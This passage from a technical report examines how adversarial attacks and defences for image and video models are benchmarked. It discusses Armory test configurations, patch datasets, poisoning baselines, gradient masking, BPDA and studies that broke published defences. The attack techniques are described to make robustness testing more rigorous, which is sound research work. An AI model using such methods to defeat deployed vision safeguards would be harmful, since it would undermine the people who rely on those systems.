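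CARLA can also render the patch as part of the scene, so it receives the same shadows and reflections as everything around it. Liu and colleagues regard this as the most realistic of the digital methods. Armory's CARLA scenarios instead use green screens and lighting data, as DAPRICOT does. This is probably for speed, because the attacks in Armory's detection tests take 1,000 or 2,000 steps and would otherwise have to run the simulator at each step.

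| | APRICOT | DAPRICOT | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the patch gets into the picture | Volunteers photographed a printed patch | Software inserts a colour-corrected patch over a green screen | Same as DAPRICOT, in a simulated scene |
| Development and test data | 138 and 873 photographs | 243 and 972 images (author's arithmetic) | Street-level detection: 31 and 30 images; tracking one pedestrian: 20 and 20 videos |
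| Attack can adapt to a new defence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unattacked version of the scene | None | Empty green screen | Empty green screen |
| Labels for ordinary objects | Incomplete | None | Supplied by the simulator |

The empty green screen also serves as a plain cover, which the list of CARLA attacks lacks. It hides the same part of the scene as the patch, so the difference between the score with the green screen and the score with the patch measures the effect of the computed pattern alone.

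Of the three datasets, only APRICOT contains photographs of real patches, but those patches can't be adapted to the defence being tested, so success against them is weak evidence that the defence works. The green-screen sets allow adaptive attacks, but a defence might succeed on them by spotting traces of the insertion that a printed patch wouldn't leave. A team that has the resources to use both should look for weaknesses with a green-screen set and use APRICOT to check that the results also hold for photographs. Other researchers have continued both lines of work. CARLA-GeAR is a separate tool for generating attack scenarios in CARLA, and *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) simulates patches on road signs, accounting for the sign's pose, location and lighting.

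### Development and test data

Researchers tune a defence on the development data and report its score on the test data, because a score on the data used for tuning would be too favourable. MITRE's page for *APRICOT* assigns these roles to the dataset's two parts. The development part has six patches and the test part has the other 54, and different people photographed each part. A defence that has merely memorised the development patches should therefore do badly on the test data. Judging by the numbers, each patch seems to have gone to one volunteer, in which case the development photographs reflect the habits of only two people (author's arithmetic).

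The overhead-image collection RESISC-45 has no default splits, according to Hugging Face, which hosts a copy, so two laboratories could easily test on different images. Armory sets the split by image number. For the UCF101 videos, it uses the first official split.

Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* shows how much a small development set can mislead. Without an attack, video compression slightly improves the tracker's overlap score on the 20 development videos, from 0.55 to 0.57, but lowers it on the 20 test videos, from 0.52 to 0.45. A team that had looked only at the development videos would have concluded that compression does not hurt tracking when there is no attack.

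The CARLA test sets are generally small, and Armory's later results for street-level detection use only 20 test images. If a score were the share of independent images the model got right, a result near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 images, compared with under 2 points with APRICOT's 873 (author's arithmetic). This is only a rough guide because detection scores count objects, not images, but small differences in scores on 20 images still deserve little trust.

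Sample size also helps in interpreting the overhead-image results, where JPEG compression seemed to lower accuracy against the patch by two points. Armory's ready-made set of attacked images has five for each of the 45 classes, or 225 in all. If the published figures come from this set, the two-point drop is about five images (author's arithmetic).

Anyone can now download Armory's test data and tune a defence on them, so the test results are a fair measure of a defence only if the researcher has not done this.

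### Why the scenarios use larger images and video

Much of the earlier research used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Armory keeps both but lists them as "academic" scenarios, and it refers readers to the literature for defence results on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels, while Armory's attacked RESISC-45 images are 224 by 224, with 49 times as many pixels (author's arithmetic). Image size affects running time as well as realism. A defence that runs several checks on every part of an image may be practical on small images but far too slow on large ones.

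The newer datasets also add tasks that MNIST and CIFAR-10 can't represent. xView has 62 classes of object in satellite images, and a detector has to locate the objects as well as classify them. UCF101 has 13,320 videos of 101 actions, so an attacker can spread a perturbation over time and a defender can compare frames. RESISC-45 is still a classification task, but its overhead scenes resemble images that someone might have a reason to tamper with.

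CIFAR-10 returned for poisoning, where Armory lists it alongside the traffic signs and a ten-class version of RESISC. It probably returned because every poisoning test requires training a model on the altered data, which takes much less compute with small images.

Licences limit who can use some of these datasets. According to Armory's *Dataset Licensing*, xView has a non-commercial, share-alike licence, so a company testing a product needs other data or separate permission. For RESISC-45 and UCF101, Armory's developers rely on fair use, an exception in US copyright law. They argue that they charge nothing and have converted the data into a new form, and they report that the creators of RESISC-45 did not answer their enquiry. A laboratory in a country without such an exception would need another legal basis. APRICOT (Apache 2.0), CARLA (MIT) and the German traffic signs (public domain) have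 permissive terms. DAPRICOT is listed only as "Creative Commons 4.0", which may or may not allow commercial use.

### What the baseline model is for

The baseline model saves teams time. It also gives testers a common reference for measuring an attack's damage and a common target for computing attacks in advance. The UCF101 baseline is a video network pretrained on Kinetics, a larger dataset, and the xView baseline is a detector pretrained on COCO. In the December 2020 traffic-sign scenario, Armory supplies the network untrained because training on poisoned data is part of the test.

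Armory lets users replace the baseline model, which is reasonable because a ban would exclude any defence that works by changing the network. But this brings back the problem with the published CIFAR-10 defences, where part of the gap between two scores may come from the networks rather than the defences.

APRICOT shows how large this effect can be. With no defence, the printed patches caused a false detection in 38% of the photographs for Faster R-CNN, 31% for RetinaNet and 17% for SSD. About a third of the patches targeted each detector, so SSD's low figure isn't due to a lack of patches made for it. A team could switch from Faster R-CNN to SSD, add a defence that does nothing, and report that it had cut successful attacks by more than half. SSD may simply report fewer objects of any kind, so its lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that it is a better detector.

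The score under attack is also misleading on its own. In Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, an undefended detector that uses colour and depth scores 0.50 under the stronger of two patch attacks, while one that uses colour alone scores 0.38. Without an attack, they score 0.90 and 0.79, so both lose about 0.4 (author's arithmetic). Adding depth improved the detector's scores but barely changed how much the attack lowered them.

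A team that replaces the network should therefore report the new network's scores with and without its defence. The difference between them shows the defence's effect, while comparing the original and new networks, both undefended, shows the effect of the architecture. These effects can't be separated this way when the network is itself the defence. For example, Armory's model files include an ordinary colour-and-depth detector and a version with "robust fusion" in its name, and the best available comparison is between the two whole networks.

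With APRICOT, replacing the network also weakens the attack, because the patches were computed for other architectures. Armory strongly recommends that teams keep one of the three original architectures, but lets them change its weights. The green-screen scenarios avoid this problem because the attack can be recomputed for the new network.

### Compression as the baseline defence against evasion

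For evasion attacks, the baseline defence is nearly always some form of compression: JPEG for images, video compression for UCF101 and single-pedestrian tracking, and MP3 for speech. Compression takes little computation, needs no training and works with almost any model. There is little reason to use a more complicated defence that can't beat it.

The strength of the JPEG compression defence varies by scenario. Armory sets the quality to 50 for the overhead images but to 10 for APRICOT, where compression therefore discards far more detail. In Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, which cover the tracking of several pedestrians at once, compression reduces the score on unattacked videos from 0.55 to 0.42. A new defence can easily beat a baseline this weak, so DIBD, which measures gains relative to the baseline, would overstate how good the new defence is.

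Some tests have no result for the baseline defence. Armory, for example, has no JPEG result for its stronger patch attack on the colour-only CARLA detector, because the attack needs gradients that Armory's JPEG code doesn't fully provide. Other defences therefore can't be compared with JPEG on the attack where the comparison would be most informative.

### A floor and a ceiling for poisoning

Many defences against poisoning are filters, which are meant to find and remove poisoned items before the final model is trained. Armory includes two well-known filters. Activation clustering sorts the network's internal responses to each class into groups and treats a suspicious group as poisoned. Spectral signatures flags items whose internal representations stand out from the rest of their class. A third method, DP-InstaHide, mixes training examples and adds noise instead of filtering.

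Armory compares these with two artificial defences, a random filter that discards items without examining them and a perfect filter that discards exactly the poisoned ones. No real defence could match the perfect filter, because it has no list of the poisoned items. Armory's developers therefore built the perfect filter into the scenario's code, where that list is available.

As an invented example, suppose a class has 1,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned. A random filter that removes 100 images will remove about ten of the poisoned ones, leaving about 90 among 900, so the poisoned share stays at about 10%. A perfect filter that removes 100 images leaves 900 clean ones. If a real filter removes 100 images, 60 of them poisoned, then 40 poisoned images remain among 900, or 4.4%.

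The random filter is a better baseline than no defence because removing data, even at random, leaves fewer training examples and fewer poisoned items. For a fair comparison, the random filter should remove as many items as the filter under test.

The same score can mean different things depending on the two limits. In an invented example, an attack succeeds on 80% of images with the trigger, and a defence reduces this to 50%. If the random filter leaves 75% and the perfect filter 5%, the defence has achieved 25 of the 70 points between them, or 36%. If the random filter leaves only 55%, the defence has achieved 5 of 50 points, or 10%, and most of the drop from 80% comes from training on less data. If the perfect filter still leaves 45%, the defence is already close to the limit, and the remaining errors have another cause, such as a trigger that hides part of the sign.

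The perfect filter sets a ceiling only for other filters. If an attacker has mislabelled 30% of the stop signs, the perfect filter throws those pictures away, while a defence that corrected the labels could keep them and might produce a more accurate model. The random filter is also a poor floor for DP-InstaHide, which doesn't remove anything.

Armory's files contain matching configurations for attacks on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, so a tester can run the same attack with no defence, either of the artificial filters, activation clustering or spectral signatures. For poisoned object detectors, Armory lists the same baseline defences but marks the results as still to be added. Evasion scenarios have no listed equivalent of the perfect filter, but the empty green screen comes close because it shows how well the model would do if a defence completely neutralised the patch.

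## Building a harness in which attacks and defences can be swapped

To compare the poisoning filters, a tester runs Armory once per filter, each time with a different configuration file. Each file specifies everything the test needs, from the dataset to the metrics. Typing `armory run` and the path to the file runs the whole test.

### One run from start to finish

The command first starts a Docker container, an isolated software environment with its own copies of Python, PyTorch and the other packages. Armory comes preinstalled in the container. The container can read the tester's working folder, so the tester can edit code outside the container and run it inside. When the run ends, Armory removes the container but keeps the results in an output folder. The `--interactive` option keeps the container open so the tester can step through the run to find a fault.

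The configuration below is a shortened version of one that Armory's developers use to test their software. The model classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. The comments after each # explain the entries and aren't part of the file.

```
{
  "scenario": {"name": "ImageClassificationTask"},  # steps of the run
  "dataset": {"name": "mnist",
              "batch_size": 64},                    # images per batch
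  "model": {"module": "armory.baseline_models.pytorch.mnist",
            "fit": false,                           # no new training
            "weights_file": "undefended_mnist_5epochs.pth"},
  "defense": null,                                  # no defence
  "attack": {"module": "art.attacks.evasion",       # location of the code
             "name": "FastGradientMethod",
             "knowledge": "white",                  # white-box attack
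             "kwargs": {"eps": 0.2,                 # perturbation budget
                        "targeted": false}},        # any error counts
  "metric": {"task": ["categorical_accuracy"],
             "perturbation": "linf"},               # largest pixel change
  "sysconfig": {"docker_image": "twosixarmory/armory"}
}
```

The budget of 0.2 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to a fifth of its full range. The attack is FGSM, a weak single-step method used here only to show that the software works.

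Inside the container, the scenario's code reads the file, runs any set-up code the tester has added, and loads the data and the model. If "fit" is true, it also trains the model. A defence that cleans the input, such as JPEG compression, becomes part of the model at this point, so every image goes through it before the network makes a prediction.

Armory's *Measurement Overview* divides the rest of an evasion test into stages, the first four of which the harness repeats for each batch:

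- "next" loads the inputs and their correct labels.
- "benign" runs the model on the unaltered inputs.
- "attack" computes the altered inputs.
- "adversarial" runs the model on the altered inputs.
- "finished" marks the end of the last batch.

The harness compares both sets of predictions with the correct labels and measures how much the attack changed the inputs. For a targeted attack, it also calculates the targeted success rate by comparing the predictions on altered inputs with the label the attacker wanted.

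Armory saves the scores in a JSON file, a text format that other programs can read. The tester can ask for averages, a separate result for every input, or both. Separate results are especially useful with small test sets, because they show whether two defences fail on the same images. Armory can also record the computing time for the model and the attack. By default, it drops any single record larger than about one megabyte, so a tester who saves detailed outputs should check that none are missing.

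### What a repeat run has to keep the same

The same configuration file can produce different scores on different versions of Armory. Since version 0.15.0, the file no longer has to specify the container version, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, a copy of the release notes on a site that indexes open-source software. The example above omits it. A tester who wants an exact repeat should write the version into the file, for instance "twosixarmory/armory:0.16.2", and report it with the scores.

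The version of the attack library also matters, because an attack can change between versions. Armory moved from ART 1.2 to 1.16 over its lifetime. In Armory 0.9.0, the developers wrote ART's default parameters into the configuration files "for clarity". This also keeps those parameters the same in a repeat run, even if ART's defaults change.

Attack parameters can differ even between neighbouring rows of one results table. In Armory's overhead detection test with colour and depth cameras, the permitted change in depth is set to 3 metres on the development data and 0.03 metres on the test data. The undefended detector scores 0.14 under attack on the development data and 0.19 on the test data. These scores don't show whether the test images are easier, because the attacker had less freedom on them.

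Random numbers affect where an attack starts, how a network trains and which items the random filter discards, so the tester has to fix the seed, the number from which the computer generates them. In poisoning tests, the tester's own set-up code runs just after Armory sets the seed and can replace it. Armory's developers later made the choice of poisoned items repeatable in version 0.9.0 and stopped shuffling the evaluation data in 0.11.1. Calculations on graphics processors can still vary slightly with the same seed, so testers need several runs for any result that depends on training.

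The data need a version number as well as the name of the split. For example, in version 0.14.0 Armory's developers replaced the 64x64 images of RESISC-10, the ten-class set of overhead images for poisoning tests, with 256x256 images. Armory's repository contains checksums for its datasets, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents that show whether two laboratories have the same file. Checksums don't cover what the software does to the data after loading, such as resizing images or cutting videos, which also changed between versions.

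A tester can also limit the number of batches, usually to save time. Since version 0.13.0, Armory has recorded the limit with the results, so readers can tell a score on the first 100 images from a score on the full test set.

### How the parts fit together

The entries in the configuration can be swapped because the code behind them follows common rules. Armory's attacks and defences are subclasses of ART classes, so they inherit those classes' functions and change only what they need to. Every ART evasion attack has a `generate` function that takes a batch of inputs and returns altered ones. An ART wrapper around the model provides functions for making predictions and calculating gradients, so an attack written for the wrapper doesn't depend on which network is inside.

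One of Armory's tutorials builds a new attack from ART's projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and keeps the total change within the budget. The new attack targets each of the nine wrong CIFAR-10 classes in turn and stops when the model makes an error. The code has about 30 lines because ART already supplies the steps, the budget and the gradient. To use it, the tester changes the attack's "module" and "name" in the configuration and adds the folder with the code, leaving the dataset, model and metrics unchanged.

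Another tutorial changes how the attack calculates its gradient. The defence blanks out half of the image at random before each prediction, so a gradient from a single pass depends on which half was visible. The attack therefore uses a copy of the model with a new gradient function, which combines the results of 100 random erasures. The evaluated model stays unchanged, because altering it would make the score meaningless.

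To replace the network, a developer writes a function named `get_art_model` that returns the new network in an ART wrapper. To replace the task, the developer writes a new scenario. All scenarios inherit from one base class, which reads the configuration, runs the stages and saves the results. Poisoning tests have their own subclass. A new scenario can keep most of this code and change only the data loading, the benign pass or the attack.

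Metrics are replaceable too, but a tester has to decide how to combine the results from individual inputs. If a speech recogniser makes one error in a two-word recording and one in an 18-word recording, the average of the two error rates is 28%, but it got only two of 20 words wrong, or 10% (invented example). Armory therefore calculates the total word error rate by dividing the total number of errors by the total number of words. Detection scores such as mean average precision (mAP) require the predictions for the whole dataset, so the harness stores them until the end.

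These scores use only the model's inputs and outputs. To measure a value inside the model, a researcher adds a *probe*, a line of code that publishes that value. A *meter* then applies a metric to it, and Armory saves the result with the other scores.

To test a defence that cleans images before classification, the researcher puts a probe after the cleaning step and uses a meter to compare the cleaned original with the cleaned attacked image. If the two are nearly identical, the defence has removed the perturbation. If they still differ a lot but the classifier labels the attacked image correctly, the protection must come from something other than removing the perturbation. On the overhead images, the same measurement could test the explanation that JPEG compression preserves a patch's large, coarse features.

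The meter must read the probe only during the benign and adversarial stages. An attack such as PGD runs the model many times while it searches, and without this restriction the meter would also measure the attack's unfinished attempts. If the name of the probe's value is misspelled in the meter's settings, the test runs normally but the meter measures nothing, and the tester finds out from a warning when the run ends.

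### When a defence does not fit the attack

The common classes ensure that Armory can load an attack and a defence together, but the attack may need something the defence doesn't provide. For example, there is no JPEG result for Adversarial Patch, the stronger attack on the colour-only CARLA detector.

The attack improves its patch by calculating how the detector's loss changes with each pixel of the patch. Let p be the patch, x the image that contains it, z the same image after compression, and L the loss. The chain rule divides the calculation into three parts:

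∂L/∂p = ∂L/∂z × ∂z/∂x × ∂x/∂p

PyTorch can calculate the first and last parts of the gradient because the detector and the placement of the patch are both PyTorch code, but it can't calculate the middle part because the JPEG defence is written outside PyTorch. Rewriting the defence in PyTorch wouldn't completely solve the problem, because JPEG rounds numbers and the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. The attacker would still need an approximation to get a useful gradient.

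The weaker attack, Robust DPatch, does have JPEG results. Armory describes the attack's patch placement as non-differentiable, so the attack can't compute its gradient in one unbroken PyTorch calculation and probably uses an estimated gradient from the ART wrapper instead.

On the 20 street-level test images, Robust DPatch reduces the undefended detector's mAP only from 0.79 to 0.72, while Adversarial Patch reduces it to 0.38. JPEG compression, used as a defence, lowers the detector's mAP under Robust DPatch further, from 0.72 to 0.64. Armory's configuration files for tracking several pedestrians also lack a JPEG test of Adversarial Patch, the stronger attack. They include Robust DPatch with and without a defence, but Adversarial Patch only without one.

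The tables for the detector that uses colour and depth include defended results for Adversarial Patch, but "defended" there probably refers to the network with "robust fusion". The release notes for version 0.14.2 describe that network as a baseline defence for this detector, although the scenario's description names JPEG. If so, the results don't contradict the explanation, because the network is PyTorch code throughout. The same heading would then cover a compression step in one table and a different network in the next, and a reader who took both for JPEG would wrongly conclude that compression works better when a depth camera is present.

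One of Armory's tutorials shows a way round the missing gradient. The defence rounds each pixel to the nearest 1/256 when the model makes a prediction. The attack uses a *proxy model*, a copy with the same weights but no rounding, and the harness then tests the resulting images on the defended model. The proxy is a good substitute because rounding moves a pixel by at most 1/512 of its range (author's arithmetic).

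The same method could fill the gaps in the JPEG columns, but compression changes an image much more than this rounding does, so the proxy would be less accurate. An attack on a proxy without compression would also be a grey-box attack, and the table would have to label it as one.

### The successor and its chains

Unlike users of the original, Armory-library users write a short Python program instead of a configuration file and install the package directly on their computer, without a container.

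The basic unit is a *chain*. According to Armory's *evaluation module*, a chain joins a dataset, any perturbations, a model, metrics and *exporters*, which save samples. One evaluation can contain several chains, which run one after another. A tester might set up the first chain without an attack, the second with PGD, and the third with PGD and JPEG compression. The tester defines the dataset, model and metrics once as defaults, so the chains can't accidentally use different data.

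The requirements for each part are also looser. In the original Armory, an attack must subclass an ART class. In the new library, anything with a name and an `apply` function for a batch of data can be a perturbation. A model needs only a name and functions for predictions and loss. This makes it easier to bring in code from outside ART. Testers can also use the library to compute an attack separately, over random changes in viewing conditions, before using it in a chain.

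A chain has no separate place for a defence. If the tester lists JPEG compression as a perturbation after the attack, the attack is computed on the undefended model and the result is a grey-box score. If the tester builds the compression into the model, the attack is computed on the defended model and the score measures robustness to a stronger attacker. Both programs would appear to test PGD against JPEG, so the tester has to report where the defence was applied.

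Two Six Labs' tutorial *Getting Started* shows how the library records a test. Special functions load the model, set up the attack and save the settings for both to MLflow, a program for tracking experiments. A tester who loads something without these functions has to record its settings by hand. The tutorial is unfinished in places, and its explanation of how to adapt a dataset breaks off in a row of question marks.

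The library covers much less than Armory did. The tutorial lists only image classification and object detection as supported tasks. Two Six Technologies says the library currently specialises in evasion attacks, with poisoning planned for later, so the older scenarios for speech, video, tracking and poisoning have no direct replacement. The package requires exactly version 1.15.1 of ART but accepts any version of PyTorch from 2.0.0. Two laboratories using the same version of the library may therefore have different versions of PyTorch, so each should save a list of its installed packages.

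The user now has to supply most of what a scenario used to define, so two laboratories can get comparable scores only if they agree on a threat model and share the whole program.

Other US government tools make tests easier to connect or repeat. NIST's Dioptra is a test platform that records each experiment and its components so that others can trace and repeat it. The Defense Department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which helped fund armory-library, has a library called MAITE with common interfaces for datasets, models and metrics. Common interfaces let a tester use one organisation's attack on another's model. Another JATIC tool, IBM's HEART, extends ART for this kind of testing.

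### What happens to scores from old versions

The original Armory repository now opens with a deprecation notice, which Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* reproduces. According to the notice, the old software is only for teams in the GARD programme, and everyone else should use armory-library. The last release of the old software was 0.19.2, and Ecosyste.ms counted no commits (saved changes to the code) in the year before its survey. Two Six Technologies' project page shows that armory-library had 73 commits from three people in a year.

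Deprecation makes an old score harder to check and extend, though it doesn't make the score wrong. A laboratory that tests a new defence with armory-library can't directly compare the result with scores from the old Armory, because the software, the attack library and possibly the data have changed. Even within the old Armory, scores from different versions may not be comparable. The table lists some of the changes recorded in the release notes.

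| Version | Change | Consequence for older scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14.2 | Stronger patch attack on CARLA detectors; tracking patch no longer leaves part of the green screen uncovered | Defences may look too good |
| 0.15.0 | New CARLA data with fewer labelling problems; clipping of UCF101 videos moves from the model to data preparation | Direction unclear |
| 0.15.3 | Witches' Brew poisoning attack no longer receives an untrained model | Attack may look too weak |
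| 0.16.5 | Correction to the CARLA metrics | Direction unclear |
| 0.18.1 | New optimiser for the CARLA attacks | Direction unclear |

If a harness mistakenly gives Witches' Brew an untrained model, it can make a defence look more effective than it is. The attack uses the model's gradients to decide how to alter the training data, and an untrained model's gradients guide it poorly. The run would still finish normally and produce a low attack success rate, which a tester could easily credit to the defence. Running the attack without any defence would expose the problem, since it would fail there too.

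Two of Armory's published CARLA tables illustrate the difficulty. The street-level results on development data come from version 0.15.2, which the developers later told users not to install because of a build error. The scores may still be correct, but anyone repeating the evaluation has to use another version. The overhead results on test data come from 0.16.1, which predates a correction to the CARLA metrics in 0.16.5. The release note doesn't identify the metric, so readers can't tell from it whether the published numbers are affected.

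Old instructions are another obstacle. Two Six Labs' *Adversarial Robustness Test Bed*, an early description of the package, explains a type of configuration that names an evaluation script. The developers replaced these scripts with scenarios in version 0.6.0, so older configuration files won't work in later versions without changes. An older edition of Armory's documentation is also still online, and it describes a different base class from the later edition. The software's citation file still gives version 0.16.4, from January 2023, so researchers who copy it may cite a version they didn't use.

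The containers help preserve old tests because they keep the packages that Armory needs. Outside a container, an old version of Armory can stop working when another package changes. An outdated reference to NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, made some runs fail, and the last two releases, 0.19.1 and 0.19.2, did little more than remove it. But a container is useful only while someone hosts it. Armory also downloads datasets and model weights from online storage. If these disappear, the checksums can verify a surviving copy but can't restore the missing files.

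Two Six Labs' *open source strategy* allows only the company's staff to merge changes into the official version, to protect the code from accidental or malicious alterations. That is a sensible rule for a testbed, but it means outside researchers depend on the company for repairs to that version. The MIT licence, however, lets others maintain their own copies.

A team that wants to compare a new defence with an old Armory score should first rerun the undefended model and the baseline defence in the Armory version reported with the score. If the results match the old ones, the team can test its new defence in the same version. If they don't match, or the old version no longer runs, the team should run all three in a current version and compare only the new scores with each other.

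## Choosing attacks strong enough to test a defence

Two laboratories that run the same weak attack with the same software version will get the same misleading score. Finding a permitted change that makes the model err proves that the model fails on that image, but if an attack finds no such change, a better one still might.

### Why a score under attack is an upper bound

A model's worst-case accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly under every change the attacker's budget allows. Its robust accuracy under a given attack is the share it classifies correctly after the one change the attack produces for each image. Robust accuracy can't be lower than worst-case accuracy, because every image on which the attack succeeds also counts as a worst-case failure, but it can be much higher, because the attack may miss changes that would have worked.

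A tester can narrow the gap by running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail on it:

worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under all attacks combined ≤ accuracy under the most damaging single attack

Averaging a model's robust accuracy over several attacks can overstate its robustness, because an attacker who has them all would try them all. Suppose a model classifies 100 unaltered images correctly. Attack A fools it on 60 of them and attack B on 50, including 20 that A missed. Robust accuracy is 40% under A, 50% under B and 20% under both combined. The average of the two separate scores is 45%, which is higher than the score under A alone. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a benchmark for image classifiers, that the earlier benchmark DEEPSEC was criticised for averaging in this way.

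For changes bounded by a norm, calculating a model's worst-case accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no permitted change can fool the model on particular images. According to Croce and colleagues, these bounds are often far too low, especially for models not trained with certification in mind.

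A weak attack also overstates some models' robustness more than others'. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers have adapted existing attacks and their default settings to existing defences, so these attacks may work badly on a new defence. Standard attacks work well on the baseline model, which is an ordinary network, so its score is probably close to its worst case. If the defended model's score is far above its own worst case, the tester will credit the defence with a gain that comes from the attack's failure.

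*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, shows one such score collapsing. The defence was an ensemble of networks trained to differ in their predictions. Its inventors had reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 1% of its range. Tramèr's team kept the same defence and pixel limit and changed only the attack.

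| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Inventors' evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack | 5% |
| The different attack, repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The inventors had run their main gradient attacks for only ten steps. Going beyond 250 steps made no further difference, so a tester could easily have taken 10% as the final result. An attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and moves back towards the original succeeded on the remaining images. The inventors had also used many attacks, but three were close variants of one another, so when one failed the others were likely to fail as well.

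### Gradient masking

The attacks on the ensemble needed more steps and more variety. Against some other defences, extra steps don't help because the gradient itself is useless. In *gradient masking*, a defence removes or distorts the gradient that the attack follows. The inputs that fool the model still exist, but the attack can't use the gradient to find them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three ways a defence can obscure the gradient, or slope, that many attacks follow. A calculation such as rounding may have no usable gradient, or numerical errors may corrupt it. Randomness in the defence may make the gradient differ from one run to the next. A long chain of calculations may shrink the gradient almost to zero or make it enormous.

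An attacker can work around each of these. For a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, as Armory's tutorial does with 100 random erasures. For a long chain, it can help to search only among inputs that the chain would leave unchanged. For a step without a usable gradient, the attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence to calculate the model's answer but substitutes a similar, smooth function to calculate the gradient.

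BPDA matters for Armory because it works against JPEG compression. A compressed image looks much like the original, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. Athalye and colleagues used this approximation to bypass JPEG, one of five image transformations that another team had tested as defences on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 0% even with the strongest of the five.

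The JPEG results for the stronger patch attack on CARLA are therefore missing because of a gap in the software, and they could be added. BPDA would be a better way to produce them than a proxy model without compression. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the non-differentiable step in both the forward and backward passes, as a proxy does, was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective than BPDA against another. BPDA keeps the real compression in the forward pass, so the attack is adaptive and the result does not need to be labelled grey-box.

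BPDA may do less damage on the overhead images than it did on ImageNet, because the attacker in the overhead scenario has to use the same pattern for every image.

### The re-evaluations of 2018 to 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the team's term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. The team broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, using the threat model each defence's inventors had chosen. Accuracy fell to 9% or less for the six and to 55% for the partly broken one, which defended a classifier of handwritten digits.

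The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the team couldn't disprove their claims. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and the other kept 15% with about half that budget. These two results make the seven failures more informative, because an attack that broke all nine defences might only have shown that the budget was too large.

Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them. The table gives examples from both studies. The perturbation budget is about 8/255 except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01.

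| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding (2018) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" images with a generative model (2018) | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding of pixel values, with adversarial training (2018) | 80% | 30% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training (2020) | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes (2019) | 57% | under 5% |
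| Diverse ensemble (2019) | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, which blends the input with other images (2020) | about 57% | 43.9% |

Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so their success against all thirteen doesn't establish a failure rate for the whole field. But they reported results for every defence on their original list, and all the teams that developed the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that didn't reply.

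The re-evaluations also changed which defence looked best. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported score of 80%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Under the stronger attack, the combination scored 30%, so adding thermometer encoding had made the model less robust. The attack used during training was too weak to prepare the model for a stronger one. Tramèr's team found the same problem in ME-Net, a defence that discards random pixels and reconstructs the image. ME-Net with adversarial training scored 32%, while the same architecture with adversarial training alone scored over 40%.

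Both studies needed experts to examine each defence in turn. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) reduced this work with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that runs without any tuning. They applied it to more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

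### Fixed suites and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack contains four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Square Attack is a black-box method that needs no gradients, so it is useful when a defence masks them. The attacks run one after another, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed, and the final score counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

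The suite's settings are all fixed, so a tester can't weaken it by choosing bad ones. Croce and Hein say it needs about as much computation as the defences' inventors had used, on average, to test them. A laboratory without specialists can therefore run it on every entry and expect nearly the same score as anyone else.

Developers know a fixed suite in advance, so they may keep adjusting a defence until the suite fails, perhaps without realising that they have only found a weakness in the suite. AutoAttack was also built for classifiers and searches for changes bounded by a norm, so it doesn't cover the printable patches in the xView and CARLA scenarios. Testers have to put together a different set of attacks for those.

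In an adaptive attack, the tester works out what a particular defence depends on. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defence that added noise to each image and rejected the image if the classifier's scores shifted in an unusual way. Its inventors claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks. The team noticed that standard attacks produce images that are either abnormally close to changing class or abnormally confident, and that the defence detected both. They therefore looked for altered images whose scores resembled those of a genuine image from another class. The final version of this attack always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

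Adjusting the settings of a standard attack would not have produced that idea, so the result of an adaptive test depends on who carries it out. Almost all thirteen defences had already undergone some adaptive testing by their inventors, who often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence. Inventors also have little incentive to find an attack that would refute their paper's claims.

Even a careful adaptive test can overestimate robustness. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one defence, which gave each class its own adversarially trained detector, to survive. But the inventors' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors at once. Fooling one was enough, so the attack wasted part of its budget. Targeting one class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another. Doubling the steps and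 using ten random starts then lowered it by only one more percentage point. Because this further drop was small and the defence was simple, the team believed they were close to the true figure, though they had no proof.

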